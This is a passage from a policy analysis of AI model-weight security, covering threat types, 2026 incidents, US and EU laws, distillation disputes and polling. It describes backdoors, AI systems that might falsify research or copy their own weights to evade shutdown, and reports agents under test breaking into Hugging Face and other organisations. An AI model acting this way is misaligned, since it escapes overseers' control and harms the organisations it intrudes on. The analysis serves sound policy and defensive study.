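OpenAI has had trouble limiting access to its research. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone who could see its code could also see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it stores much of its most sensitive work separately, with strict controls.

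### Sabotage and hidden changes

An attacker can do damage by tampering with a model, without stealing it. Someone who can change the weights, or the data and code that produce them, might insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular signal. The model could pass ordinary tests and then fail, or help an enemy, at a critical moment.

Nevo uses the danger of backdoors to explain why companies spend too little on security. If a foreign government plants a backdoor in a model to use in a war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so it has little commercial reason to look for the backdoor. The harm would fall on the army or electric utility using the model. Nevo has states in mind, but an employee who wanted to damage the company or a criminal who wanted to blackmail it could also try to plant a backdoor.

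Defending against sabotage takes different measures from defending against theft. A limit on outgoing data does not stop an attacker who corrupts the model without taking anything out. The developer has to control who can alter the model, record every change and check incoming material. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose holding all outside data in a separate area until it passes a screening. They admit that reliable screening for data designed to corrupt a model is an unsolved research problem.

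AI systems may themselves be in a position to sabotage research, and background checks on staff would not reveal this. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code. Transformer points out that a sufficiently capable model could falsify figures, hide inconvenient results or steer researchers in the wrong direction while they built its successor.

### AI systems that copy themselves

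For many safety advocates, the most important reason to secure weights is self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies its own weights to a computer its developer does not control. This reason is also the most specific to AI. A system pursuing some goal might find that it could not achieve that goal if its developer retrained it or shut it down. If it had copied its weights elsewhere, shutting down the original would no longer stop it. To run a copy of a frontier model, however, the system would have to rent or take over many expensive chips.

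Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to steal its own weights as "a distinct form of insider threat". They expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with those against states, but their draft does not yet include measures specifically for misaligned AI.

The limit on outgoing data is the clearest case of overlap, because it would apply equally to a spy, an angry employee or the model itself. Under the draft, the machines that hold the weights would sit in a closed area with a physical cap on how fast data could leave it. A full copy of a two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to send over a connection of ten gigabits per second, but 200 days under a cap of ten gigabytes a day.

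Such a cap would require staff to move anything large on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that it might make training one model across several distant sites infeasible.

Other defences against spies don't work against AI systems. A developer can interview an engineer's former colleagues and ask about foreign contacts, but it can't vet a model this way. The developer has to test the model's behaviour and restrict what it can access.

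In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Record reported that Hugging Face found the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no sign of tampering with its public models. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI later said that its agent had also accessed four accounts on four other services.

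OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own security tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that it found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.

These incidents show that models under test can enter real systems without authorisation, which a sceptical lawmaker could have dismissed as speculation before July 2026. They are not evidence that any model has tried to copy itself, because all of them were intrusions into other organisations and none involved the theft of weights.

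The incident is limited evidence about ordinary use. According to Transformer, the OpenAI models were running without their usual guardrails, and OpenAI (2026) stated that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. But developers use unreleased models internally, and those are the models whose weights they most need to protect.

Just Security notes that neither company noticed the intrusions until days or weeks afterward. If a developer took a week to notice that a model had copied itself, it would be too late. This is a good argument for measures that don't depend on detection, such as a physical cap on outgoing data.

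Quartz reported that OpenAI said afterwards it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. The company could do this because, as far as anyone has reported, it still controlled every copy.

### How the threat changes the measures

All these reasons support protecting model weights, but they lead to different rules.

| Threat named | Measures it favours | What those measures can miss |
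|---|---|---|
| A foreign state | Vetting by nationality, limits on exports, heavily guarded sites | A disloyal citizen; an AI system that misbehaves |
| Insiders | Fewer people with access, approval by two people, limits on outgoing data | Changes made by an AI system that staff trust |
| AI systems | Limits on outgoing data, human approval of sensitive actions, restricted access for agents, a means of shutdown | A person who carries out a drive |
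| Criminals and terrorists | Basic hardening: prompt software updates, strong logins, few copies of the weights, outside security tests | A top-priority operation by a leading state |
| Saboteurs | Records of every change, screening of incoming data, checks on code before it runs | Copying that changes nothing |

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI development threatened humanity's existence. He later told a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He called for mandatory background checks and possibly for limits on hiring foreign nationals, like those in the aerospace industry. Such rules might stop some spies, but they would not restrain the uncontrolled AI that he resigned over, and they could drive away the Chinese researchers whom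 Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep.

Naming AI itself as the threat doesn't necessarily lead to weight security requirements either. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, and would require companies to build the means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A shutdown order is of little use if another copy of the model is running elsewhere, so such a bill depends on the weights being secure.

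The published draft also generally excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the intrusion at Hugging Face, which helped prompt the bill, might therefore not count under it.

The same choice comes up within a single security standard. Thiergart and colleagues would let the construction rules for a secure site depend on whether the developer worries mainly about the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, autonomous AI and the theft of research methods. A company that prepared only for thieves could follow the standard and still lack protections it would need against its own models.

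### A bill that names no country

One rule can cover several of these threats. For example, part of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department to report security incidents. She introduced the bill on 2 June 2026, before the intrusions became public, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee.

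The first kind of incident on its list is the "theft, unauthorized access, unauthorized acquisition, or exfiltration of model weights". This includes cases in which a model "autonomously attempts to exfiltrate such model weights" or to get into systems that contain them. The company would have to make a first report within 72 hours of discovery, whether the incident involved a Chinese officer, a bribed employee or the model itself. It would also have to report credible evidence of attempts and of serious weaknesses.

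A separate clause of the bill covers attempts by a "foreign adversary" to obtain sensitive information or intellectual property about AI, including through insiders, but it doesn't define the term or name any country. That clause probably wouldn't cover an employee who passed research notes to an American rival, though the bill would cover one who passed on model weights, whoever received them.

Other clauses cover sabotage and model behaviour. A company would have 72 hours to report poisoned training data or unauthorised changes to a model's safety filters, and seven days to report "unauthorized autonomous action" that posed a significant risk to national security or to the department. The bill makes no exception for testing, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could qualify if it posed such a risk and the company held a relevant contract.

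An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June lists the risk that a "covered nation", a category in defence law that includes China, might steal or weaponise AI separately from the risk of unauthorised copying of model weights. The second risk covers thieves of any origin, but listing the foreign threat separately gives lawmakers an opening to treat it more severely.

S. 4656 is a limited example of a security rule because it is only a proposal and would bind only developers with contracts to supply frontier models to the Defense Department. It would also require reports rather than stronger protection, so a company with poor security could comply fully with that part of the bill by reporting every incident on time. The deadline runs from discovery, so a company that took weeks to notice an intrusion could still report it on time. The bill's definition of an incident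 would be more useful in a law that also set a minimum standard of security.

### Who justifies the costliest protection?

The reasons that don't involve China support such a minimum, but they don't clearly support the highest security level. In *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), RAND sets out 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, and says a developer could phase them in within six to 12 months. A lawmaker worried only about criminals and disgruntled employees could support a law requiring all 262 controls.

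Stronger security costs much more. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would require tens of billions of dollars and expects that the government would have to own them. No terrorist group is likely to assemble the 1,000 specialists that SL5 is meant to withstand, and a single insider certainly couldn't. If state attackers were not a concern, most of the extra spending would be unnecessary.

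More than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts made a similar distinction in *AI Security Priorities* by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026). They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority. Studying how AI systems might attack the computers they run on did not make the top ten for importance, but came fifth for cost-effectiveness. The lead author and two others work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers, and they acknowledge that it could profit from some of the recommendations.

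An AI system might one day be able to do the work of 1,000 expert hackers. Its developer would then need something like SL5, which is security built to stop a leading state, to contain the system even if no spies were trying to steal it. The incidents of July 2026 don't come close to showing this, because breaking into an ordinary company is much easier than escaping from an isolated site built to that standard. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 will mainly be used by a company close to automating its AI research, but they explain the need mostly by the efforts that states would make to steal or sabotage such a system.

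An advocate could avoid choosing between the two levels by asking for particular measures from the highest level. A cap on outgoing data, for example, would help contain an AI system and does not require walls that block radio signals or a ban on windows. She could also ask for preparation instead of immediate protection. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to the highest level within six months of deciding to, and Nevo argues that having this option would not in itself slow down AI.

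Developers may not reach even the cheaper level of security unless a law requires it. The *International AI Safety Report* found that some developers had committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. According to The Indian Express, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue wrote that competition is too intense for AI leaders to give up speed for security. DePue's claim supports Aschenbrenner's argument for government action, but lawmakers could justify requiring the same minimum security of all developers without deciding whether China is the main danger.

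## Which security rules were enacted, and on what grounds

No American law sets a minimum standard for how every frontier developer must protect model weights, but governments have adopted several narrower rules since 2024. Some address the danger that foreign states will steal American models, and others address the danger that the models will cause a catastrophe.

Congress addressed AI security mainly through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers the Defense Department's own AI, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers its contractors, and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) covers security advice from the National Security Agency (NSA). The table also includes SB 1047, a California bill that failed.

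| Provision | Whom it binds | What it requires | Threat in the text | Main reason given | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of the costliest models | Reasonable protection against intruders; a means of shutdown | Sophisticated attackers, misuse | Catastrophic harm | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| National Security Memorandum (October 2024) | Federal agencies | Track spying on American AI and warn developers | Foreign states | American leadership and security | Trump issued his own AI memorandum in June 2026 |
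| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Exporters of chips and closed weights | Licences for exports; security at approved foreign data centres | Foreign adversaries, misuse | National security | The Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (Code: July 2025) | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Adequate cybersecurity | Theft, leaks, insiders | Harm to public safety and society | Act in force; signing the Code is voluntary |
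| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a plan that covers weight security | "Internal or external parties" | Catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (December 2025, later amended) | Large frontier developers | A similar plan; faster incident reports | Much as in California | Catastrophic risk | Takes effect in January 2027 |
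| NDAA section 1512 | Defense Department | A security policy for its AI | Tampering, model extraction, jailbreaks | Safe military use | In force |
| NDAA section 1513 | Defence contractors | Follow a new security framework | Skilled hackers, insiders, tampering | Risks to the department | In force; contractors' duties depend on new purchasing rules |
| NDAA section 6601 | NSA | Publish security guidance | "Nation-state adversaries" | Foreign theft, American leadership | In force; no guidance publicly known |

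### Laws that bind developers

SB 1047 would have come closest to a general duty to secure weights. It would have required developers to have reasonable technical, physical and administrative protections against unauthorised access before training a model that cost more than $100 million. The protections would have had to take account of "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, patient attackers who often work for states. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, justified it by the danger that AI could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill named no country. One of its sponsors was the political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety.

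Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after a campaign in which some opponents warned that the bill would help China. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill from Wiener. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from tampering or transfer. Each company chooses the level of protection, so one that promised only SL2 on RAND's scale and met it would comply. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, far less than strong security costs.

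SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If Chinese spies copied a model, the developer would not have to report the theft under that clause until it led to such harm. Chinese espionage was therefore probably not the main concern of the lawmakers who wrote the clause.

New York's legislature passed stronger wording in June 2025. Its RAISE Act called for protections against "sophisticated actors" and for reports of any theft or "escape" of weights that increased the risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

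The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct duty. A company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU justifies this duty by citing the harm such models could do to public health, safety, rights or society as a whole.

The accompanying Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. Those who sign it must state which attackers their security should withstand. The list must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and anyone else the developer expects to face, so it covers foreign spies only if the developer expects to face them. The Code also treats a model that might copy itself as a kind of insider threat. It exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since stealing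 such a model would add little danger.

### Federal measures against foreign theft

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected their weights. His National Security Memorandum a year later made foreign operations against American AI companies a top intelligence priority and told agencies to give developers the warnings they needed to keep their inventions secure. It gave developers no new duty to protect weights.

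Trump, who had revoked the 2023 order, issued his own memorandum in June 2026. In it, he told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models faster, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA*.

Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, published a week before he left office, went further. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it set security conditions for foreign data centres that wanted large numbers of advanced American chips. It imposed these duties on private companies largely because of foreign adversaries. The rule controlled where companies could send weights but would have done little about how well developers guarded them in the United States. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule,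 calling it too complex and a burden on innovation.

### From the playbook to section 6601

The argument about Chinese theft is easiest to trace into law through the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), the House bill, endorsed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), for an NSA "playbook."

The sponsors made clear that they had China in mind. In the announcement from Representative Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), Representative Darin LaHood accused the Chinese Communist Party of "aggressively targeting" American AI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, gave as a reason that "the U.S. must win the AI race." The announcement also cited evidence that DeepSeek had used "illegal" distillation to learn from American models, although it is doubtful that any American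 law forbids this. The bill itself mentions neither China nor DeepSeek.

The House bill never passed on its own, and a copy from January 2026 still lists it as a proposal. But a much reduced version of its main idea had become law a month earlier as section 6601.

| Point | House bill, June 2025 | Section 6601, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | An "AI Security Playbook" | "Security guidance" |
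| Attackers | States and "other highly resourced actors" | "Nation-state adversaries" |
| Danger | Theft | Theft and sabotage |
| AI covered | Systems whose theft would gravely threaten national security, with autonomy and self-improvement among the examples | "Advanced" AI, with no further test |
| Model weights | Named | Not named |
| Government project | Analysis of a hypothetical, highly secure project to build advanced AI | None |
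| Outside experts | The NSA must consult developers and a research centre | The NSA may collaborate with them |
| Deadlines | Progress report after 90 days, final report after 270 | None |
| Public version | Required | Optional |

Section 6601 leaves out several parts of the House bill that safety advocates might have wanted. The House bill's definition of an attacker could have included a rich criminal or terrorist group, but section 6601 excludes such groups. It also drops "model autonomy" and "self-improvement", which the House bill gave as examples of abilities that would make a model dangerous to lose. These abilities most worry people who fear losing control of AI, and including them would have made the NSA consider such systems, even if only as targets for theft.

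The House bill required the research centre to have already studied how to secure AI models from states and "other highly resourced actors". RAND fits that description, and the NSA might then have adopted its security levels.

Advocates would disagree about the removal of the government project. The NSA would have had to determine which security levels needed heavy government involvement and describe how the government might build advanced AI in a guarded environment with vetted staff. Aschenbrenner wanted a project like this, and Gladstone had just published a study of one. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a secret national project, would presumably welcome its removal.

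Section 6601 improved on the House bill by extending the guidance to supplier security and to sabotage, which a playbook on theft could have left out. It also made the guidance a standing task of the NSA's AI Security Center, which may update it as threats change.

The changes probably came from the Senate. Sen. Mark Kelly's office announced a companion bill in *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, and its summary already refers to "security guidance", "theft or sabotage" and the AI supply chain. In the announcement, Kelly and his co-sponsor, Todd Young, justified the bill by citing the threat from "foreign adversaries" and did not mention China. Young said protecting technology was necessary for American leadership. Kelly connected the bill to his plan for AI that is "safe, transparent, and accountable", a broader reason than the House sponsors gave.

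The House sponsors cited the threat of Chinese theft to argue for the original bill, but even that version would have produced only guidance and required nothing of developers. It stated that its analysis of government involvement gave no authority for regulation or enforcement.

### What contractors must do

Section 1513 is the closest to a federal security mandate. It requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, then change its purchasing rules so that contractors must follow it. The framework applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such AI, and it covers model weights, source code, training data and training methods. A frontier developer that sold a model to the military would therefore have to protect the model's weights as well as the connection through which soldiers used it.

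The framework must concentrate on the most capable systems, which are likely to attract the most capable attackers. For the strictest category, contractors must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", the government's term for systems that handle matters such as intelligence, weapons and military command. This standard is more demanding than anything in the California or New York laws. The framework must also cover insiders, corrupted training data and tampering, so it addresses many dangers that have nothing to do with China.

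In *CMMC For AI?* (2026), the lawyer Matthew Ferraro suggests that the rules may become unofficial standards for the wider industry because the Pentagon buys so much. Frontier models give a further reason to expect this. If a developer kept one copy of a model under military protection and another under ordinary protection, a thief would target the second, so the developer would have to protect every copy to protect the military's model properly.

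But these requirements are fragile as a safety rule because they apply only while a developer sells to the department. A developer can choose not to sell, or it can lose the department's business. Basumallik and colleagues describe a serious dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms in February 2026.

Congress also told the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefits of security, and to consider the effect on American "technological leadership". A contractor that objects to strict rules on those grounds can therefore cite the law.

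The Defense Department may give speed a lot of weight. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and accepts the risks of "imperfect alignment" as smaller than those of moving too slowly. However, Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, counts cybersecurity as a part of AI safety on which Hegseth and Congress seem to agree. Hegseth includes secure use in his definition of responsible AI.

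Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, but the department had to give Congress a progress report by 16 June 2026. Contractors' duties will remain uncertain until the department changes its purchasing rules.

Section 1512 gave the department the same deadline to adopt a security policy for its own AI. The policy covers tampering, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and "model extraction", a term that can include distillation. Section 1512 also required a report by 31 August 2026 on subjects including the department's use of AI from companies based in "foreign countries of concern". The concern here is that the Pentagon might use Chinese models, a risk that better protection of American weights would not reduce.

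### Do theft laws spare developers?

Lawmakers may cite foreign theft mainly to justify laws that direct agencies and contractors. The laws that bind developers may be based on catastrophic risk and name no country. These texts allow a rough test of this hypothesis.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all put duties on developers because of what their models might do, and SB 1047 would have done the same. None of the four needed the threat of Chinese theft as a justification.

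The evidence fits the first half of the hypothesis less well. Section 6601 and the 2024 memorandum both direct agencies, and both respond to foreign spying. But the Diffusion Rule imposed duties on companies on national security grounds until the Trump administration dropped it. Section 1513 binds contractors, as the hypothesis predicts, but its stated purpose is to reduce risks to the Defense Department from the AI it uses, and foreign theft is only one of those risks.

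Sections 1513 and 6601 also name no country, so the absence of country names does not distinguish the two groups. House sponsors did talk about China when they introduced the bill behind section 6601. Congress was much more willing to name Chinese companies when restricting them. Kraus reports that other parts of the same act ban DeepSeek's app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems and its models from the Defense Department. Another part restricts American investment in sensitive technology linked to "countries of concern", including China, and authorises $150 million a year for two years to carry this out, while section 6601 authorises no money of its own.

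The different kinds of rule may also reflect the different powers of those who wrote them. Congress wrote its rules into a defence bill, which is a natural place to give orders to the Pentagon, its contractors and the intelligence agencies. States regulate companies that do business within their borders and have little authority over foreign policy, so even a Californian legislator who wanted to stop Chinese espionage would have had good reason to write about catastrophic risk. If this explanation is right, the pattern is weak evidence about which argument works better.

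A better test would compare two federal bills that imposed the same duty on all developers, one justified by Chinese theft and the other by catastrophe. Congress has passed neither. So far, the two arguments have accompanied different kinds of rules. The state laws apply to every large frontier developer but let each choose its own security measures, while section 1513 requires much more of a smaller group. Europe's law applies broadly and imposes a real duty, but its standard of "adequate" protection is vague.

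### In 2026, theft came to mean distillation

Congressional proposals against Chinese theft in 2026 often concerned distillation, which means copying a model by querying it. Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly copy American models this way, then consider putting them on a trade blacklist or imposing financial sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Moolenaar, a sponsor of the NSA playbook, also co-sponsored the bill.

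Huizenga pointed to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and said it was "critical we prevent China from stealing these technological advancements". But Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, so theft of its weights was a greater danger than distillation, and penalizing distillers would not protect the weights.

A report from the House select committee on China took a similar position. According to the Straits Times article, it proposed treating such copying as industrial espionage, referring cases to the Justice Department and considering whether to blacklist DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also supported a centre where American companies could share information about distillation, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun to do among themselves.

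The executive branch also focused on distillation. In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation and recommended defences to American companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and promised countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

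A bipartisan bill in October came closer to the earlier approach. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, develop guidance for countering distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). One sponsor stressed that staying ahead was expensive for American companies and feared that distillation rewarded stealing over innovation. This bill, too, would provide only advice, and only on distillation rather than weight theft.

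By November the subject had moved further from weight security. In a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China wrote that Beijing was "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". But the investigation had examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. None of the three is a frontier developer with a leading American model for China to steal. All three used Chinese models in their businesses, for tasks such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

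The committees made 12 recommendations. The ones described in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* would keep Chinese models out of government systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. Two other groups of recommendations in the committees' report cover sharing threat information and strengthening defences, and penalising "illicit extraction". The reported bans would protect Americans from Chinese models but would not make American model weights any harder to steal.

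The committees also wanted an American alternative to the cheap Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the committees had asked whether American policy on open-weight models gave companies a good enough choice. An obvious way to improve the choice is for American developers to publish the weights of more capable models, but then China and terrorists could get those models without stealing them. Advocates who had warned of Chinese theft in order to keep dangerous weights under control could therefore find the same committees encouraging developers to release weights.

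The committees recognise part of the danger in this. They warn in their report that users can remove the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model for a few thousand dollars, but the same objection applies to an American one.

Sanctions are politically easier than security rules because they target foreign companies and may protect the sales of American developers, which have themselves complained to Congress about distillation. A security mandate would cost those developers money. Lawmakers can therefore respond to Chinese theft without requiring anything of American companies, which seriously weakens the threat of theft as an argument for a mandate.

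### The missing guidance and the next defence act

Congress dropped the House bill's deadlines, which would have required the NSA to send its final report, with a public version, by 14 September 2026. By November, there was still no public sign of guidance under section 6601. The NSA's list of AI publications includes joint advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI, but that appeared in May 2025, seven months before the act. The agency may have given the guidance to developers privately, since section 6601 allows a classified version. The September advisory on distillation could partly satisfy the section, but it does not cover break-ins or bribed employees.

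The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 does not appear to require AI developers to secure model weights. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The summary from its technology subcommittee, in the committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, lists no such requirement. The subcommittee did propose a programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses within the Defense Department, and another to get new models into use quickly.

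Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found the House bill friendlier to industry than the Senate's, which was sometimes more rigid. The two chambers still had different bills in July, so the final act could contain stronger rules, such as Gillibrand's proposed duty to report stolen weights (S. 4656).

### How much credit the argument deserves

Section 6601 is the best evidence that the China-theft argument has influenced law. House sponsors warned of Chinese theft when they introduced the original bill, and Congress enacted part of it six months later. Fear of foreign theft probably helped produce the provision, because theft and sabotage by foreign states are the only dangers it addresses.

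It is harder to credit safety advocates with the bill. Its four sponsors included the leaders of the House select committee on China, who did not need a safety group to draw their attention to Chinese spying. DeepSeek's success had given them a vivid example a few months earlier. ARI endorsed the bill, but that does not show it persuaded anyone.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a stronger claim about section 1513, writing in a review of the fiscal 2026 act that it "directly advocated for this provision". The review lists five provisions as wins, but section 6601 is not among them. If ARI's account is right, a group that had campaigned against Chinese model "piracy" helped win the strictest security requirement in the act. But ARI has an interest in claiming success, and showing that its advocacy made the difference would take evidence from people in Congress.

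ARI's explanation of section 1513 never mentions China. ARI praises the provision for protecting military AI from tampering, insecure suppliers, corrupted data and theft, and for rewarding contractors that build security in from the start. These arguments concern whether the armed forces can rely on what they buy. The Pentagon had also finished a general cybersecurity scheme for contractors in autumn 2025, according to Ferraro, so adding AI to it was a fairly small step that Congress might have taken anyway.

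Worry about the Chinese threat may have privately given some legislators a reason to support section 1513. Early drafts, lobbying emails or interviews with congressional staff could show whether it changed any votes or clauses, and why the House bill lost its deadlines and its wider definition of attackers. Without such evidence, advocates can fairly credit the China-theft argument with at most one provision that directs the NSA to give advice, and perhaps with helping to pass another that binds military contractors.

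## What polls and message tests show

Polls could show whether mentioning China makes voters more likely to support security rules, though they can't show what changed a vote in Congress. A researcher would randomly assign people different reasons for the same rule, then compare the groups' support. No published study appears to have done this for the security of model weights. The closest is an experiment on AI and the military that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019.

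### An experiment on the arms race

Zhang and Dafoe told all 2,000 of their American respondents that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in autonomous weapons, surveillance and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. The rest each read one of three short news articles, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes:

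- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- An arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two proposals. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard at cooperating with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

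The article about staying ahead of China and the one quoting Hawking did little to change people's answers, but the one quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%.

This is a poor result for nationalist arguments, but it is little evidence about theft, because no article mentioned stolen models and no question concerned security at AI companies. Even the control group had just read about Chinese spending on weapons, so readers of the nationalist article may have learned nothing new from it. The articles also quoted different people, and the Hawking article had no clear effect although it contained the same warning as the Musk one. Musk's name or the exact wording may have mattered as much as the argument.

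The experiment also showed that people who want to compete with China don't necessarily oppose working with it. Support for the two proposals was almost uncorrelated (−0.05). GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports a correlation of −0.12 among readers of the Musk article, which is still weak. Voters probably see no contradiction when an advocate asks for both protection against Chinese spies and talks with Beijing, as Mark Beall did.

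### Support for a duty to secure models

The AI Policy Institute has asked several times whether the law should make AI companies protect their models. It polled 1,481 voters from 1 to 5 June 2024 and published the results in *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*. Later that month it polled 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that most of them supported stricter security at AI companies and worried that China would steal the most powerful models, but gave no percentages for either.

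The AI Policy Institute asked about security twice in a poll of 1,228 people from 19 to 21 January 2025 (*AIPI Toplines*, 2025). It asked again in a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

| Date | Thief named in the question | Did the question mention drawbacks? | Support | Oppose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | "Hostile actors" | Not in the published summary | 80% | 4% | AI Policy Institute |
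| January 2025 | "Foreign adversaries" | No | 68% | 9% | AI Policy Institute |
| January 2025 | "Foreign adversaries like China" | Yes | 64% | 15% | AI Policy Institute |
| June 2026 | "Foreign governments" | Yes | 70% | 14% | AI Policy Institute |

Large majorities supported a security mandate on every question. Support was lowest on the only question that named China and highest on the one that named no foreign power. The mention of China may not explain the lower support, because when the Institute added China to its question in January 2025, it also added the objection that the rules would be burdensome and deter innovation. Naming China might have raised support while the objection lowered it, and the poll can't separate the two effects. Still, these results give no evidence that advocates need to mention China to win voters' support.

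The January 2025 poll ran over the three days around Trump's inauguration and the release of DeepSeek's R1, so few respondents can have had R1 in mind. About two-thirds of Americans favoured mandatory cybersecurity before the model became a political event.

Republicans and Democrats differed little. In June 2026, 71% of Republicans, 65% of Democrats and 74% of independents supported the security mandate. With roughly 350 respondents from each party, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven points between Republicans and Democrats. In January 2025, the two parties were both at 64% on the question about China.

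Republicans seem keener than Democrats on measures aimed at China. On 18 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked another 1,023 likely voters about three bills on AI chips. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 77% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats supported the only bill whose description names China, a gap of 18 points, compared with nine and 11 for the other two. This bill would also make demands of American allies, which may explain part of the difference.

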